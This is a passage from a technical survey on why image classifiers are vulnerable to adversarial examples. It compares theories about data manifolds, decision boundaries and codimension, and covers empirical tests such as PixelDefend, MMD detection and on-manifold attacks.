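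Weight decay, a standard training option, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. The training data keep restoring the first weight but not the others. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, each step multiplies the other weights by 0.9999, so after 23,000 steps they are ten times smaller. If the first weight stays at 1, the nearest point where the label changes for D = 3,072 is then 0.87 away instead of 0.18. Starting with weights a tenth of the size would have the same effect.

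### Networks trained on flat data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that simple neural networks have the same weakness. Their network has m hidden units and computes

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, ⟨wᵢ, x⟩)

The sign of N(x) is the predicted label. Training changes only the vectors wᵢ, which start at random with a length of about 1. Each uᵢ stays fixed at +1/√m or −1/√m. All data lie on a flat subspace so, as in the linear example, training never changes the part of each wᵢ perpendicular to that subspace.

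Let a be the share of hidden units that are active on an input, and b the share of the D dimensions that the data leave unused. With high probability, the part of the network's gradient perpendicular to the data has length at least √(ab/2). If half of the units are active and the data leave 90% of the dimensions unused, this lower bound is 0.47. If the network's output on an input is 1, a change of length about 2 might then be enough to flip the label. By comparison, an input with 3,072 coordinates of size 1 has length 55.

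A steep gradient at one point doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because the network may flatten out further on. Melamed and colleagues therefore also proved that one exists. They found that the same direction, up to sign, works for every input on the subspace. But the guarantee is loose. If a quarter of the units are active and push towards the other label, and b is again 0.9, the theorem allows a perturbation about 48 times as large as the network's output. The proof also requires many more unused dimensions than hidden units. For CIFAR-10-sized inputs, this condition permits at most eight hidden units, which they describe as a limitation of their technique.

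Their experiments went beyond these conditions. They trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to the 32 directions of greatest variation. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted or off-manifold attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the data subspace. This is good evidence that the starting weights cause the vulnerability in these cases.

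Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect of the starting weights disappears if training continues to convergence. With the usual loss functions, a network can always lower its loss by making its correct scores larger, so the learned weights keep growing while the unused ones stay the same. In the linear example, the nearest label change is 0.87 away once the first weight reaches 10. But the weight grows logarithmically, and reaching 10 would take about 220,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. The objection is therefore correct in the limit, but Haldar and colleagues accept that the starting weights can still matter in a training run of ordinary length.

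They propose a cause that survives convergence. In their model the data form clusters, and an input from cluster r is

x̃ = M·x + ζᵣ + ω

Here x is a d-dimensional signal, M maps it into a D-dimensional space, and ω is a little noise. The offset ζᵣ is random but the same for every input in the cluster, like a faint mark that one camera leaves on all its pictures. Inputs in the same cluster don't vary in the extra D − d dimensions, but the offsets differ between clusters, so the network learns to use them.

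Haldar and colleagues proved that a converged two-layer network classifies new inputs from these clusters correctly with high probability, but has adversarial examples both on and off the manifold. If d is fixed, their bound on the ℓ∞ size of the off-manifold perturbation goes to zero as the dimension gap D − d grows, while their bound on its ℓ2 size only levels off. The offsets help predict the label and an attacker can reverse them, so they would count as useful non-robust features in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues. In this model, the off-manifold and feature-based explanations describe the same thing.

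In simulations with d = 100, weight decay or smaller starting weights improved robustness only slightly, as one would expect if the network relies on learned offsets. Haldar and colleagues also put a grey border around MNIST digits, which adds dimensions without changing the distances between images. As the border grew, smaller ℓ2 changes were enough to fool the network, until the effect levelled off. This supports the idea that the dimension gap matters, but it doesn't test the role of the offsets, because the border is the same in every image.

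They then trained networks on photographs of dogs and churches at widths of 64, 128 and 320 pixels. By one method, the estimated intrinsic dimension of the images stayed between 21 and 23, but the networks for higher resolutions were easier to fool with the same ℓ∞ budget. This is partly because that budget allows an ℓ2 change five times as large at 320 pixels as at 64.

### Tilting the boundary along narrow directions

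Real image data varies at least a little in most directions. A classifier can use the directions with little variation to fit its training set, which barely affects its clean accuracy but greatly reduces its robustness. Tanay and Griffin (2016) analysed this for linear classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

Suppose that the data are normally distributed, with variance v₁ along a main direction and a much smaller variance v₂ along a narrow one. Let θ be the angle between the classifier's weight vector and the main direction. Tilting the boundary so that θ grows from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the label of a share

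(1/π) · [ arctan( √(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₂ ) − arctan( √(v₂/v₁) · tan θ₁ ) ]

of the inputs. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 10⁻⁶, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels. But for an input that lies on the main axis, the distance to the boundary shrinks by a factor of 6.3. A test set would barely register the difference between the two classifiers.

Tanay and Griffin show how training can cause such a tilt. In their artificial dataset, the left half of each image is random noise and the right half is all black or all white. They trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. It learned to ignore the left half, and fooling it required turning the right half visibly grey. They then replaced 5% of the training images with pure noise, which nobody can classify.

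The tilt of the new boundary is its angle from the boundary of the nearest-centroid classifier, which chooses the class whose average image is closer. With suitable regularisation, a penalty that favours small weights over a perfect fit, the tilt was only about 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every noise image, the tilt rose to 87°, and barely perceptible changes to an image could fool it.

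The same happened with a classifier trained to separate 3s from 7s in MNIST. The angle rose from about 4° at the strongest regularisation to 83° at the weakest. Test error was lowest at intermediate settings, and at the weakest settings the classifier was both less accurate on new digits and easier to fool. As regularisation weakened, its weight vector contained more of the directions in which the data vary little, but none of those in which the data don't vary at all, because these can't help to fit the training set. The untrained weights in the linear example, by contrast, matter most in the directions where the data don't vary.

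Regularisation also depends on how the pixels are scaled. When Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel to have the same variance before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle was 86°. Rescaling had put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image that rarely vary. After a similar rescaling of all the main directions of variation, a change of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change the label.

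Tanay and Griffin suggest that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting. The relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because learning patterns that help on new photographs isn't overfitting. Tanay and Griffin also allow that a boundary may tilt along a narrow direction because that direction is informative. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability (2019)* conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt, which would keep attacks on a robust network closer to the image manifold.

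Tanay and Griffin reject the idea that high dimension itself causes adversarial examples. When they enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels wide, the ℓ2 change needed to fool a linear classifier on 99% of them rose from 4.6 to 31, roughly in proportion to the width, and looked no less conspicuous. This agrees with the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues on enlarged digits. But in photographs that gain real detail with resolution, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the change needed per pixel shrinks as resolution rises. Extra dimensions do harm only if the classifier gives them weight, and a well-regularised linear classifier on enlarged digits need not give them more weight than the picture requires.

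### Training points cover too little of the surroundings

Adversarial training gives the network labels for points off the manifold, but in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue that it covers far too few of them. To withstand every attack of size ε, a classifier has to be right everywhere within ε of the manifold. This region is a tube with the full dimension of the input space, even if the manifold is only a surface. Adversarial training covers only the balls of radius ε around the training inputs.

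For n training inputs on a manifold of dimension d and volume V, the balls fill at most a share of about

n · (ε^d / V) · ( 2π / (D − d) )^(d/2)

of the tube. The share goes to zero as the codimension D − d grows. In high dimensions, nearly all of the tube's volume lies close to its outer surface, almost a full ε away from the manifold. A ball of radius ε reaches such a point only if its centre is almost directly below it.

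For example, one of their artificial datasets, PLANES, consists of two parallel squares, 20 units wide and 2 units apart, with one class on each. Balls of radius 1 around its 450 training points cover both squares completely. But in codimension 500, these balls fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1 around the squares.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training input, doesn't have this difficulty. When a point moves straight off a flat surface, its squared distance to every training input on that surface grows by the same amount, so the closest input stays the closest. The label changes only when the point gets near the other class. For data on two parallel flat pieces of dimension d, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that a method with guarantees only inside balls around the training inputs needs at least 2^(d/2) times as many training inputs as nearest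 neighbours, which is about a thousand times as many for d = 20.

Attacks smaller than 1 still fooled networks adversarially trained on PLANES with ε = 1, and even smaller attacks worked as the codimension rose. Increasing the number of training points to 1,682 and then 6,498 helped, but the nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors with only 450. Such failures are less certain in general than the volume bound might suggest, because the bound limits what training guarantees. A network doesn't behave arbitrarily between the balls and may extend the right answer into the gaps, though in this experiment the networks often failed to do so.

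On MNIST the advantage of nearest neighbours is less clear. Perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.5 reduced an adversarially trained network to 0% accuracy and left nearest neighbours at 78%, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell had designed these perturbations for the network. An attack designed for nearest neighbours fooled nearest neighbours but not the network. Some of the resulting digits had started to look like the target class, and a perturbation of size 0.5 is large enough to turn any digit uniform grey. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints (2019)* applies the idea to networks by replacing the balls with the regions closest to each training input. It reports leading results for its time on MNIST and competitive ones on CIFAR-10.

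A robust boundary can also require a more complex network. Take two circles with the same centre and radii 1 and 3, one for each class. A boundary made of straight segments needs only 3 to separate them, but it needs 8 if it also has to stay at least 0.9 away from both circles. For spheres in many dimensions, the number of flat pieces can grow exponentially with the dimension.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measured the direction of attacks on ordinary networks trained on these two circles. Most perturbations were within 10° of perpendicular to the circle, but random directions often are too:

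| Codimension | Attacks within 10° of perpendicular | Random directions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

At high codimension, the result gives almost no evidence on whether attacks favour leaving the manifold. In codimension 1, the only directions perpendicular to each circle are inwards and outwards in the plane of the circles, and one of these leads straight to the other class. The 88% there may only mean that the attacks move towards the other circle. Codimension 10 is the most informative case, but a perpendicular step there can also lead partly towards the other class.

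### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how a deep network's decision boundary might end up so close to the data. In their example, red and blue clusters of training points are spread over a flat sheet inside a cube. When they trained a network on such data, the boundary ran almost parallel to the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones. One might have expected vertical walls between the clusters instead.

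"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" divides training into two phases. In the first, the "clinging" phase, misclassified points pull the decision boundary towards the data manifold from wherever it started. In the second, the boundary bends around the clusters and forms shallow dimples. The dimples can stay shallow if the network's output changes steeply in the direction perpendicular to the manifold, because the boundary then needs to be only slightly above or below a point to give it a confident label. The same steepness lets an attacker cross the boundary with a tiny perpendicular step. The altered image is then in a region that the network labels as the target class, although inputs there don't look like that class.

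On CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated. This fits the two phases but is weak evidence for them, because the distance was already small at the start and a single average isn't enough to determine the shape of the boundary.

The main evidence comes from splitting perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part off it. For each dataset, Shamir and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs it. They slightly changed each of the k numbers in the code and recorded how the reconstruction changed, which gave them k directions along the approximate manifold. They then attacked a classifier with PGD in the ℓ2 norm and measured how much of each perturbation lay in these directions. In a second experiment, they forced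 the attack to stay on or off the approximate manifold at every step.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions on the approximate manifold (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Length of the whole perturbation divided by its on-manifold part | 3.68 | 5.59 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio for a random direction | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the attack's effect due to the on-manifold part | 8% | 4% | 2% |
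| Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Distance needed off the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack | 1.03 times | 1.01 times | 1.02 times |

Almost all of an attack's effect can clearly come from the part that lies off this approximate manifold. This result is less striking when compared with the random directions in the third row. If the classifiers had favoured off-manifold directions, the ratio would be higher for attacks than for random directions, but it is slightly higher on CIFAR-10 and lower on MNIST and ImageNet. The last three rows add little, because they all follow from the first ratio if the classifier is roughly linear near the image. With a ratio of 5.5, for example, an on-manifold attack needs about 5.5 times the distance, and the on-manifold part accounts for about 3% of the effect.

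These figures support the codimension argument better than the claim that networks become especially steep in directions off the manifold. The classifiers were about as steep in a typical off-manifold direction as in a typical on-manifold one, and attacks left the manifold because nearly all directions do. The off-manifold steepness is still a flaw, since an ideal classifier would be almost flat in directions that never distinguish one class from another.

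The approximate manifold is also coarse. On CIFAR-10, the reported average ℓ2 distance between an image and its reconstruction was 7.9, while an adversarial perturbation was about 0.3 long. The reported mean squared error implies a smaller distance of about 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation. Because the directions come from the reconstruction, they may differ from the true directions at the image.

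The on-manifold parts of the perturbations resembled changes of class. On an 8 that the network took for a 2, they opened the loops of the digit, and on an aeroplane that it took for a ship, they coloured the ground blue. The off-manifold parts looked like noise. Shamir and colleagues use this to explain why perturbations against adversarially trained networks resemble the target class. They argue that adversarial training deepens the dimples, which lengthens the perpendicular route, so the best attack includes more movement along the manifold. In the feature-based account, the resemblance instead arises because the robust network has stopped using non-robust features.

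Shamir and colleagues also explain the relabelling experiment geometrically. Suppose the first network's boundary passes a distance ε below the cats and ε above the dogs. The attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each dog up by 2ε, and the experiment swaps their labels. A new network has to put its boundary between each altered image and its original position, so it ends up with nearly the same boundary as the first and labels natural cats as cats. In three dimensions, this works because only one direction is perpendicular to the sheet. An image manifold has thousands of perpendicular directions, and the explanation doesn't show why the new network would extend its labels along the same ones. Shamir and colleagues list the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as the main open problem for their model.

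*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* objects more generally that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and co-workers also found some on it. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are a clear case, since every attacked point stays on its sphere.

### Errors in random noise

Random noise is almost entirely off-manifold when the codimension is high, so a classifier's errors on noisy images are another sign of how it behaves there. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise (2019)* links these errors to adversarial examples. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image, and let p be the probability that the classifier gets the noisy image wrong. Suppose that the error region near the image is a half-space, which means that it lies entirely beyond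 a flat boundary at distance r. Only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and this has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. It crosses the boundary with probability p = Φ(−r/σ), so

r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.23 from the image. The noise typically has a length of σ√D, which is 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical noisy copy is about 24 times farther from the image than the nearest error is.

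A geometric result like the one for caps on a sphere shows that no error region with probability 1% under this noise can be further from the image than the half-space. Any classifier with this error rate therefore has an error within 0.23 of the image, whatever its architecture or the shape of its boundary. Moving the nearest error beyond that distance requires a lower error rate in noise.

The linear example fits the formula exactly. With D = 3,072 and noise of σ = 0.1, about 3.8% of noisy inputs get the wrong label, and the formula gives a distance of 0.18. With D = 100, such errors are so rare that no practical test would find one. In the study, models trained on noisy images still made many errors around most CIFAR-10 test images, so the errors weren't limited to a few difficult images.

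The relation means that a classifier can be vulnerable to small attacks without any unusual structure, such as scattered pockets of error. A flat boundary and an ordinary error rate in noise are enough. The relation doesn't explain why the errors in noise occur. Untrained weights, a tilted boundary or gaps between training inputs could all produce them.

### Where the predictions differ

These accounts all allow accurate classifiers to fail close to the data, but they disagree about what should make the failures better or worse:

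| Account | Prediction that sets it apart | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained weights | Smaller starting weights make off-manifold attacks much harder but hardly affect on-manifold ones | Holds on artificial data and reduced MNIST; the gain is slight when clusters have offsets |
| Cluster offsets | The vulnerability survives convergence, and the ℓ∞ change needed goes to zero as the dimension gap grows | Simulations agree; no direct test of the offsets on images |
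| Boundary tilting | Weak regularisation makes a classifier easier to fool and less accurate on new inputs | Holds for linear classifiers; untested in this form for deep networks |
| Codimension | Adversarial training leaves errors between the training inputs, while nearest neighbours avoid them | Holds on PLANES; mixed on MNIST |
| Dimpled manifold | The boundary first approaches the whole manifold, and the network becomes steeper across it than along it | Visible in two and three dimensions; extra steepness appears only on CIFAR-10 |
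| Errors in noise | The error rate in noise sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error | Follows mathematically |

Two of these explanations conflict most directly over adversarial training. Haldar and colleagues argue that it replaces the low-dimensional data with balls of full dimension, which closes the dimension gap and should remove off-manifold vulnerability. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that these balls can still miss nearly all of the space around the manifold. The errors on PLANES support this second argument, at least when training points are scarce. Haldar and colleagues acknowledge that the enlarged data would need many more samples.

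Results also differ on how far an attack has to move an input. In the model of Haldar and colleagues, the ℓ2 bounds for on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations are of comparable size when the dimension gap is large. Shamir and colleagues measured on-manifold distances about four to six times as large as unrestricted ones. Both results can hold, because upper bounds needn't match the true distances. But the difference suggests that a model with well-separated clusters and learned offsets leaves out part of what happens in image classifiers, or that the autoencoders missed some of the directions along which real images vary.

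## Measuring whether attacks leave the data manifold

It is often unclear whether even an unattacked photograph lies on the manifold of natural images. Kindermans and Staats (2022) point out in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that lenses distort pictures and file compression leaves faint artefacts. Every test of where adversarial examples lie therefore uses a stand-in for the manifold. Shamir and colleagues used autoencoders. Other researchers have used probabilities from a generative model, statistical comparisons between batches of images, flat patches through neighbouring images, and artificial images whose manifold they defined themselves.

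### Probability under a generative model

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, proposed that adversarial examples fool classifiers because they lie where the training distribution has very little probability. To estimate the probability of an image, they used PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts an image one pixel value at a time, row by row. At each step it gives every possible value a probability that depends on the values before it. The probability of the whole image is the product of these:

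p(x) = Πᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Because the product is extremely small, the usual measure is bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of pixel values. A higher figure means a less probable image. Even an extra 0.1 bits per dimension makes a CIFAR-10 image about 10⁹² times less probable.

Song and colleagues trained PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked a classifier that had 92% clean accuracy, changing each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, and ranked every attacked image among the N training images:

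p-value = (1 + number of training images that are no more probable) / (N + 1)

For example, if 499 of 50,000 training images are no more probable than the new image, the p-value is 0.01. Images from the training distribution should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and those of clean test images nearly were. Attacked images had much lower p-values. The drop was smaller, but still clear, for DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both look for the smallest change that fools the classifier.

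Random noise had the same effect on probability. When Song and colleagues changed each pixel value by a random whole number between −8 and 8, 9,874 of 10,000 test images had more than 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of the clean ones. Clean CIFAR-10 images averaged about 3.0 bits. Some increase is expected, because a random choice among 17 equally likely numbers carries log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits, and no model can average much less than that on the noisy images. The classifier still got 87.3% of the noisy images right. An image can therefore become extremely improbable without fooling the classifier, so low probability alone doesn't explain why adversarial examples work.

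Song and colleagues reply that nothing in the data guarantees this resistance to noise. They describe a classifier that gives the original network's answer if an image has fewer than 4.5 bits per dimension and a random label otherwise. They calculate that it would be right on 90.6% of clean images but only 11.0% of noisy ones. As in the linear example with untrained weights, good accuracy on natural inputs barely constrains how a classifier behaves off the manifold.

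If low probability causes the errors, making an image probable again should correct them. PixelDefend goes through the image and replaces each value with the most probable one within 16 brightness steps. Song and colleagues compared it with feature squeezing, which only reduces the number of colours and smooths the image. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 with attacks of up to 8 brightness steps. The "repeated gradient steps" attack is a simple form of PGD.

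| Defence | Clean images | Repeated gradient steps | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Feature squeezing | 84% | 0% | 75% | 78% |
| PixelDefend | 85% | 46% | 80% | 78% |

Feature squeezing contains no model of natural images, but it did about as well as PixelDefend against the two attacks that make minimal changes. Recovery from those attacks therefore mainly shows that such changes are fragile. PixelCNN helped much only against the attack that uses more of its perturbation budget. These attacks were also not designed to get around PixelDefend, and Kindermans and Staats note that later attackers defeated it.

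### Why probability can mislead

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a generative model can give unrelated images a higher probability than images like those it was trained on. They trained Glow, an invertible generative model, on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension, while the house numbers of SVHN averaged 2.389, and fewer bits mean a higher probability. A model trained on the clothing in Fashion-MNIST likewise gave a higher probability to MNIST digits (1.833 bits) than to new pictures of clothing (2.958 bits). PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, which are also common generative models, had the same fault.

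A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher probability, so the effect depends on which dataset the model is trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues partly explained the effect, for a simplified version of Glow, by how much the pixel values vary in each dataset. The same effect occurs with a normal distribution. Suppose a model describes inputs as 3,072 independent normal values with standard deviation 1. Inputs whose values have a standard deviation of only 0.5 lie nearer the centre, where the density is about 10⁵⁰⁰ times higher than at a typical sample from the model. But the model would almost never produce such an input, because the region near the centre is so small.

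A high probability is therefore poor evidence that an image lies on the manifold. House numbers would easily pass the test of Song and colleagues, which flags only low probabilities. Song and colleagues noticed that PixelCNN detects changes that lower the probability much more readily than changes that raise it.

The objection is weaker against their comparison between clean and attacked versions of the same images, because differences in subject can't explain why PixelCNN gave the attacked versions lower probabilities. But the random-noise result suggests that the probabilities fell because pixel values no longer followed smoothly from their neighbours. A natural image with a lot of fine texture can also get a low probability for this reason.

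### Comparing batches of images

Other researchers have asked whether attacked and natural inputs follow the same distribution, without estimating the probability of any single input. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which looks for a function whose average differs as much as possible between two distributions P and Q:

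MMD(P, Q) = sup over f in F of | E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] |

Here X comes from P, Y comes from Q, and F is a set of permitted functions. In practice, one computes the MMD using a kernel, a formula for how similar two inputs are. The MMD is large if inputs within each batch resemble each other more than they resemble inputs from the other batch. To check whether a value is surprisingly large, one shuffles the two batches together many times and recomputes the MMD after each shuffle. If the original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference counts as statistically significant.

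Grosse and colleagues applied the test to handwritten digits, Android malware and medical data. It detected batches of 10 to 100 adversarial inputs with statistical confidence, and 50 were often enough. It can't identify which inputs in a batch have been altered. Carlini and Wagner later reported that the test failed on CIFAR-10, which seemed to suggest that adversarial photographs follow the natural distribution.

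*Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reproduced the test's failure to detect attacks on CIFAR-10, but attributed it to how the test was set up. The earlier version used a Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two images by the straight-line distance between their pixel values. If two images are 15 apart and an attack moves one of them by 1.7 at a right angle to the line between them, the distance grows only to 15.1 and the kernel's value barely changes. The earlier version also used a kernel width that had not been tuned to the task.

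Attacked images may not be independent of each other, for instance when an attacker makes several from one original. Gao and colleagues found that a measure of dependence rose by up to 14% in two such cases. This dependence makes the ordinary test raise false alarms more often than its stated rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues corrected this by resampling the data differently, and they also replaced the Gaussian kernel with one that compares features computed by a trained classifier.

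They concluded that natural and adversarial images do come from different distributions. *USAD* (2026) continues work on such tests. But a classifier's features are a doubtful guide to the manifold, because an attack is designed to change what the classifier computes. Gao and colleagues provided better evidence by applying two kernels directly to the pixels, one with a tuned width and one based on a neural network. Both also did much better than the original test.

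Even a perfect two-sample test would not show whether attacks leave the manifold. If a classifier gets 5% of natural inputs wrong and nearly all attacked inputs wrong, the two sets must have different distributions, because attacked inputs fall in the classifier's error region far more often. This is true even if the attacked inputs are all on the manifold. For example, a good two-sample test would distinguish natural points on the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues from attacked ones, although the attacked points are also on the spheres.

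### Distance to the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far adversarial examples are from the manifold. They made four claims:

- Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold.
- Other adversarial examples exist on the manifold.
- On-manifold adversarial examples are generalization errors, meaning ordinary mistakes on new data.
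- For a given type of model and training, better generalization does not make ordinary attacks easier.

For the first claim they needed a manifold they knew exactly. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, each shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated at random, as images of 28 × 28 pixels. Six numbers describe the transformation. For a given letter and typeface, the images therefore form a six-dimensional surface in a space of 784 dimensions. A differentiable program, the decoder, turns the six numbers z into an image, so a gradient search can look for the point on the surface closest to an adversarial example x̃:

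π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂

Stutz and colleagues attacked their classifiers with a version of PGD that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. The closest point π(x̃) was almost always the original image x, so the distance to the manifold was about the same as the length of the perturbation δ:

‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖₂ ≈ ‖x̃ − x‖₂ = ‖δ‖₂

The perturbations must have been nearly perpendicular to the surface. If the attack had moved the input along the surface, the closest point would have moved with it and the distance between them would have been near zero.

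For EMNIST, an enlarged version of MNIST, no exact decoder exists. Stutz and colleagues instead approximated the manifold near each adversarial example with a flat patch through the original image and the 50 images closest to the adversarial example. Each adversarial example's distance from this patch was again about the length of the perturbation. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave similar results on both datasets. The method needs the original image, so it couldn't serve as a detector.

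They conclude that adversarial examples have zero probability under the data distribution, a stronger claim than Song and colleagues make. This is easy to see on EMNIST, because some background pixels have the same value in every image and an attack changes them. But if a manifold has no thickness, almost any change to the pixels, even the faintest noise from a camera sensor, produces an image with zero probability.

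Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect perpendicular attacks. Let g(x) be the expected loss at x, and suppose training has made it constant on the manifold. For any nearby point x′ on the manifold, the mean value theorem gives

0 = g(x′) − g(x) = ⟨∇g(ξ), x′ − x⟩

for some point ξ between x and x′. As x′ approaches x, the difference x′ − x points along the manifold and ∇g(ξ) approaches ∇g(x). The gradient is therefore perpendicular to every direction along the manifold, and an attack that follows it leaves the manifold.

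The argument holds only if the loss is exactly constant, not just nearly constant. For example, suppose a linear classifier has a first weight of 10 and 99 other weights that together form a vector of length 10, and the data lie along the first coordinate between 1 and 2. The usual logistic loss is below 0.00005 everywhere on the data, so it is nearly constant. But the gradient always points along the weight vector, at 45° to the data. We can therefore infer little about the direction of an attack from low training loss.

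### Searching for errors on the manifold

To find adversarial examples on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues changed the numbers from which the decoder makes an image instead of changing its pixels. For an image with code z and label y, the attack looks for a change ζ that solves

max over ζ of L( f(dec(z + ζ)), y ), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η

where f is the classifier, L is its loss and η is 0.3. Every image that this search produces comes from the decoder. On FONTS the decoder is exact. On the other datasets, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generative model with a ten-number code for each class, so that an altered 5 would still be a 5. They required that the original label remain the most likely one under the data distribution.

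On-manifold adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones. Ordinary perturbations resembled random noise, while on-manifold changes removed the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These changes were usually larger than ordinary perturbations when measured in pixels. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, many on-manifold examples looked unrealistic because the generative models weren't good enough.

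Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. As the number grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together, especially on FONTS and EMNIST. This makes sense because an on-manifold adversarial example, like a test error, is a natural input that the classifier gets wrong, but it is found by deliberate search. Training on such examples improved test accuracy on FONTS, especially when there were few training images. The gain was smaller on EMNIST and almost disappeared on Fashion-MNIST, where the learned manifolds were less accurate. Training on adversarially chosen shifts, rotations and other simple transformations restored the gain.

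However, on-manifold attacks can succeed even when test error is low. Gilmer and colleagues found that attacks on their spheres succeeded even against a network with no test errors. Each sphere has 499 dimensions, while the surfaces Stutz and colleagues studied have between 6 and 10. In so few dimensions, an error region too small to show up in a test is less likely to be close to many inputs.

For the fourth claim, they compared test error with the success rate of ordinary attacks. More training data reduced test error but barely changed the success rate, except in adversarially trained networks, where the two were clearly related. Nearly 100% of attacks succeeded on some networks whatever their test error, so the success rate could not show a relationship there. But the result was similar for attacks with lower success rates, and on CelebA when they used the average size of the perturbation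 instead of the success rate.

This suggests that a network can learn the manifold better and remain just as vulnerable to attacks that leave it. In adversarial training, the network also has to learn about off-manifold changes, and on FONTS it needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Stutz and colleagues infer that classifiers can be both accurate and robust if they have enough data.

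They therefore dispute the trade-off theorem of Tsipras and colleagues, arguing that its attacker changes the true label. In the example with 10,000 weak features, shifting them by 0.06 makes the other class about 3.5 million times more likely than the original one, even if x₁ keeps its original value. The result is therefore no longer an adversarial example under the definition of Stutz and colleagues. For photographs, the strength of this objection depends on whether the dataset's statistics or a person's judgment determines the true label. A faint pattern might make "deer" the most likely label statistically, but a person would still see a cat.

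### Curves with known labels

Stutz and colleagues gave each class its own manifold, so an on-manifold attack could never cross from one class into another. Kindermans and Staats object that classes often touch; for example, a handwritten 7 can look exactly like a 1. They made a dataset, Squiggles, in which a program can check the true label at any point on the manifold. Each image is a 60 × 60 pixel line drawing of a curve, and the classifier has to predict whether the curve crosses itself.

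The program starts with a list of random numbers, called the latent code, and uses it to compute 100 points on a curve. These points determine both the image and the label, so after any change to the code, the program can find the new label by checking whether the new curve crosses itself. Kindermans and Staats made two versions. Taylor describes a curve with 14 numbers. SineNet, which the main experiments use, has 1,200 numbers and curvier lines.

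A ResNet-34 classifier trained on 66,355,200 SineNet images, each used only once, classified 98.75% of test images correctly. Its accuracy was 97.95% when trained on about two million images and 89.35% when trained on about 33,000.

To measure how hard an image is to classify, they looked for the smallest change to its code that alters the true label. They guided this search with a network trained on the Taylor curves, so that the ResNet's mistakes would not influence the result. A change of 0.01875, the smallest they tried, altered the true label for only 6% of ordinary test images, but for 53% of the images that the ResNet got wrong. Most ordinary mistakes were therefore on curves that almost crossed themselves, or only just did.

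PGD on the pixels, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, reduced accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%. The change is very hard to see, and the attack fooled the network on easy curves as well as difficult ones. Kindermans and Staats then applied PGD to the latent code, which keeps every image on the manifold. They tried nine budgets from 0.01875 to 4.8, and the most effective, 0.075, reduced accuracy only to 94.8%. The error rate was 94% lower than under the pixel attack, and the remaining errors tended to be on curves that people would also find difficult.

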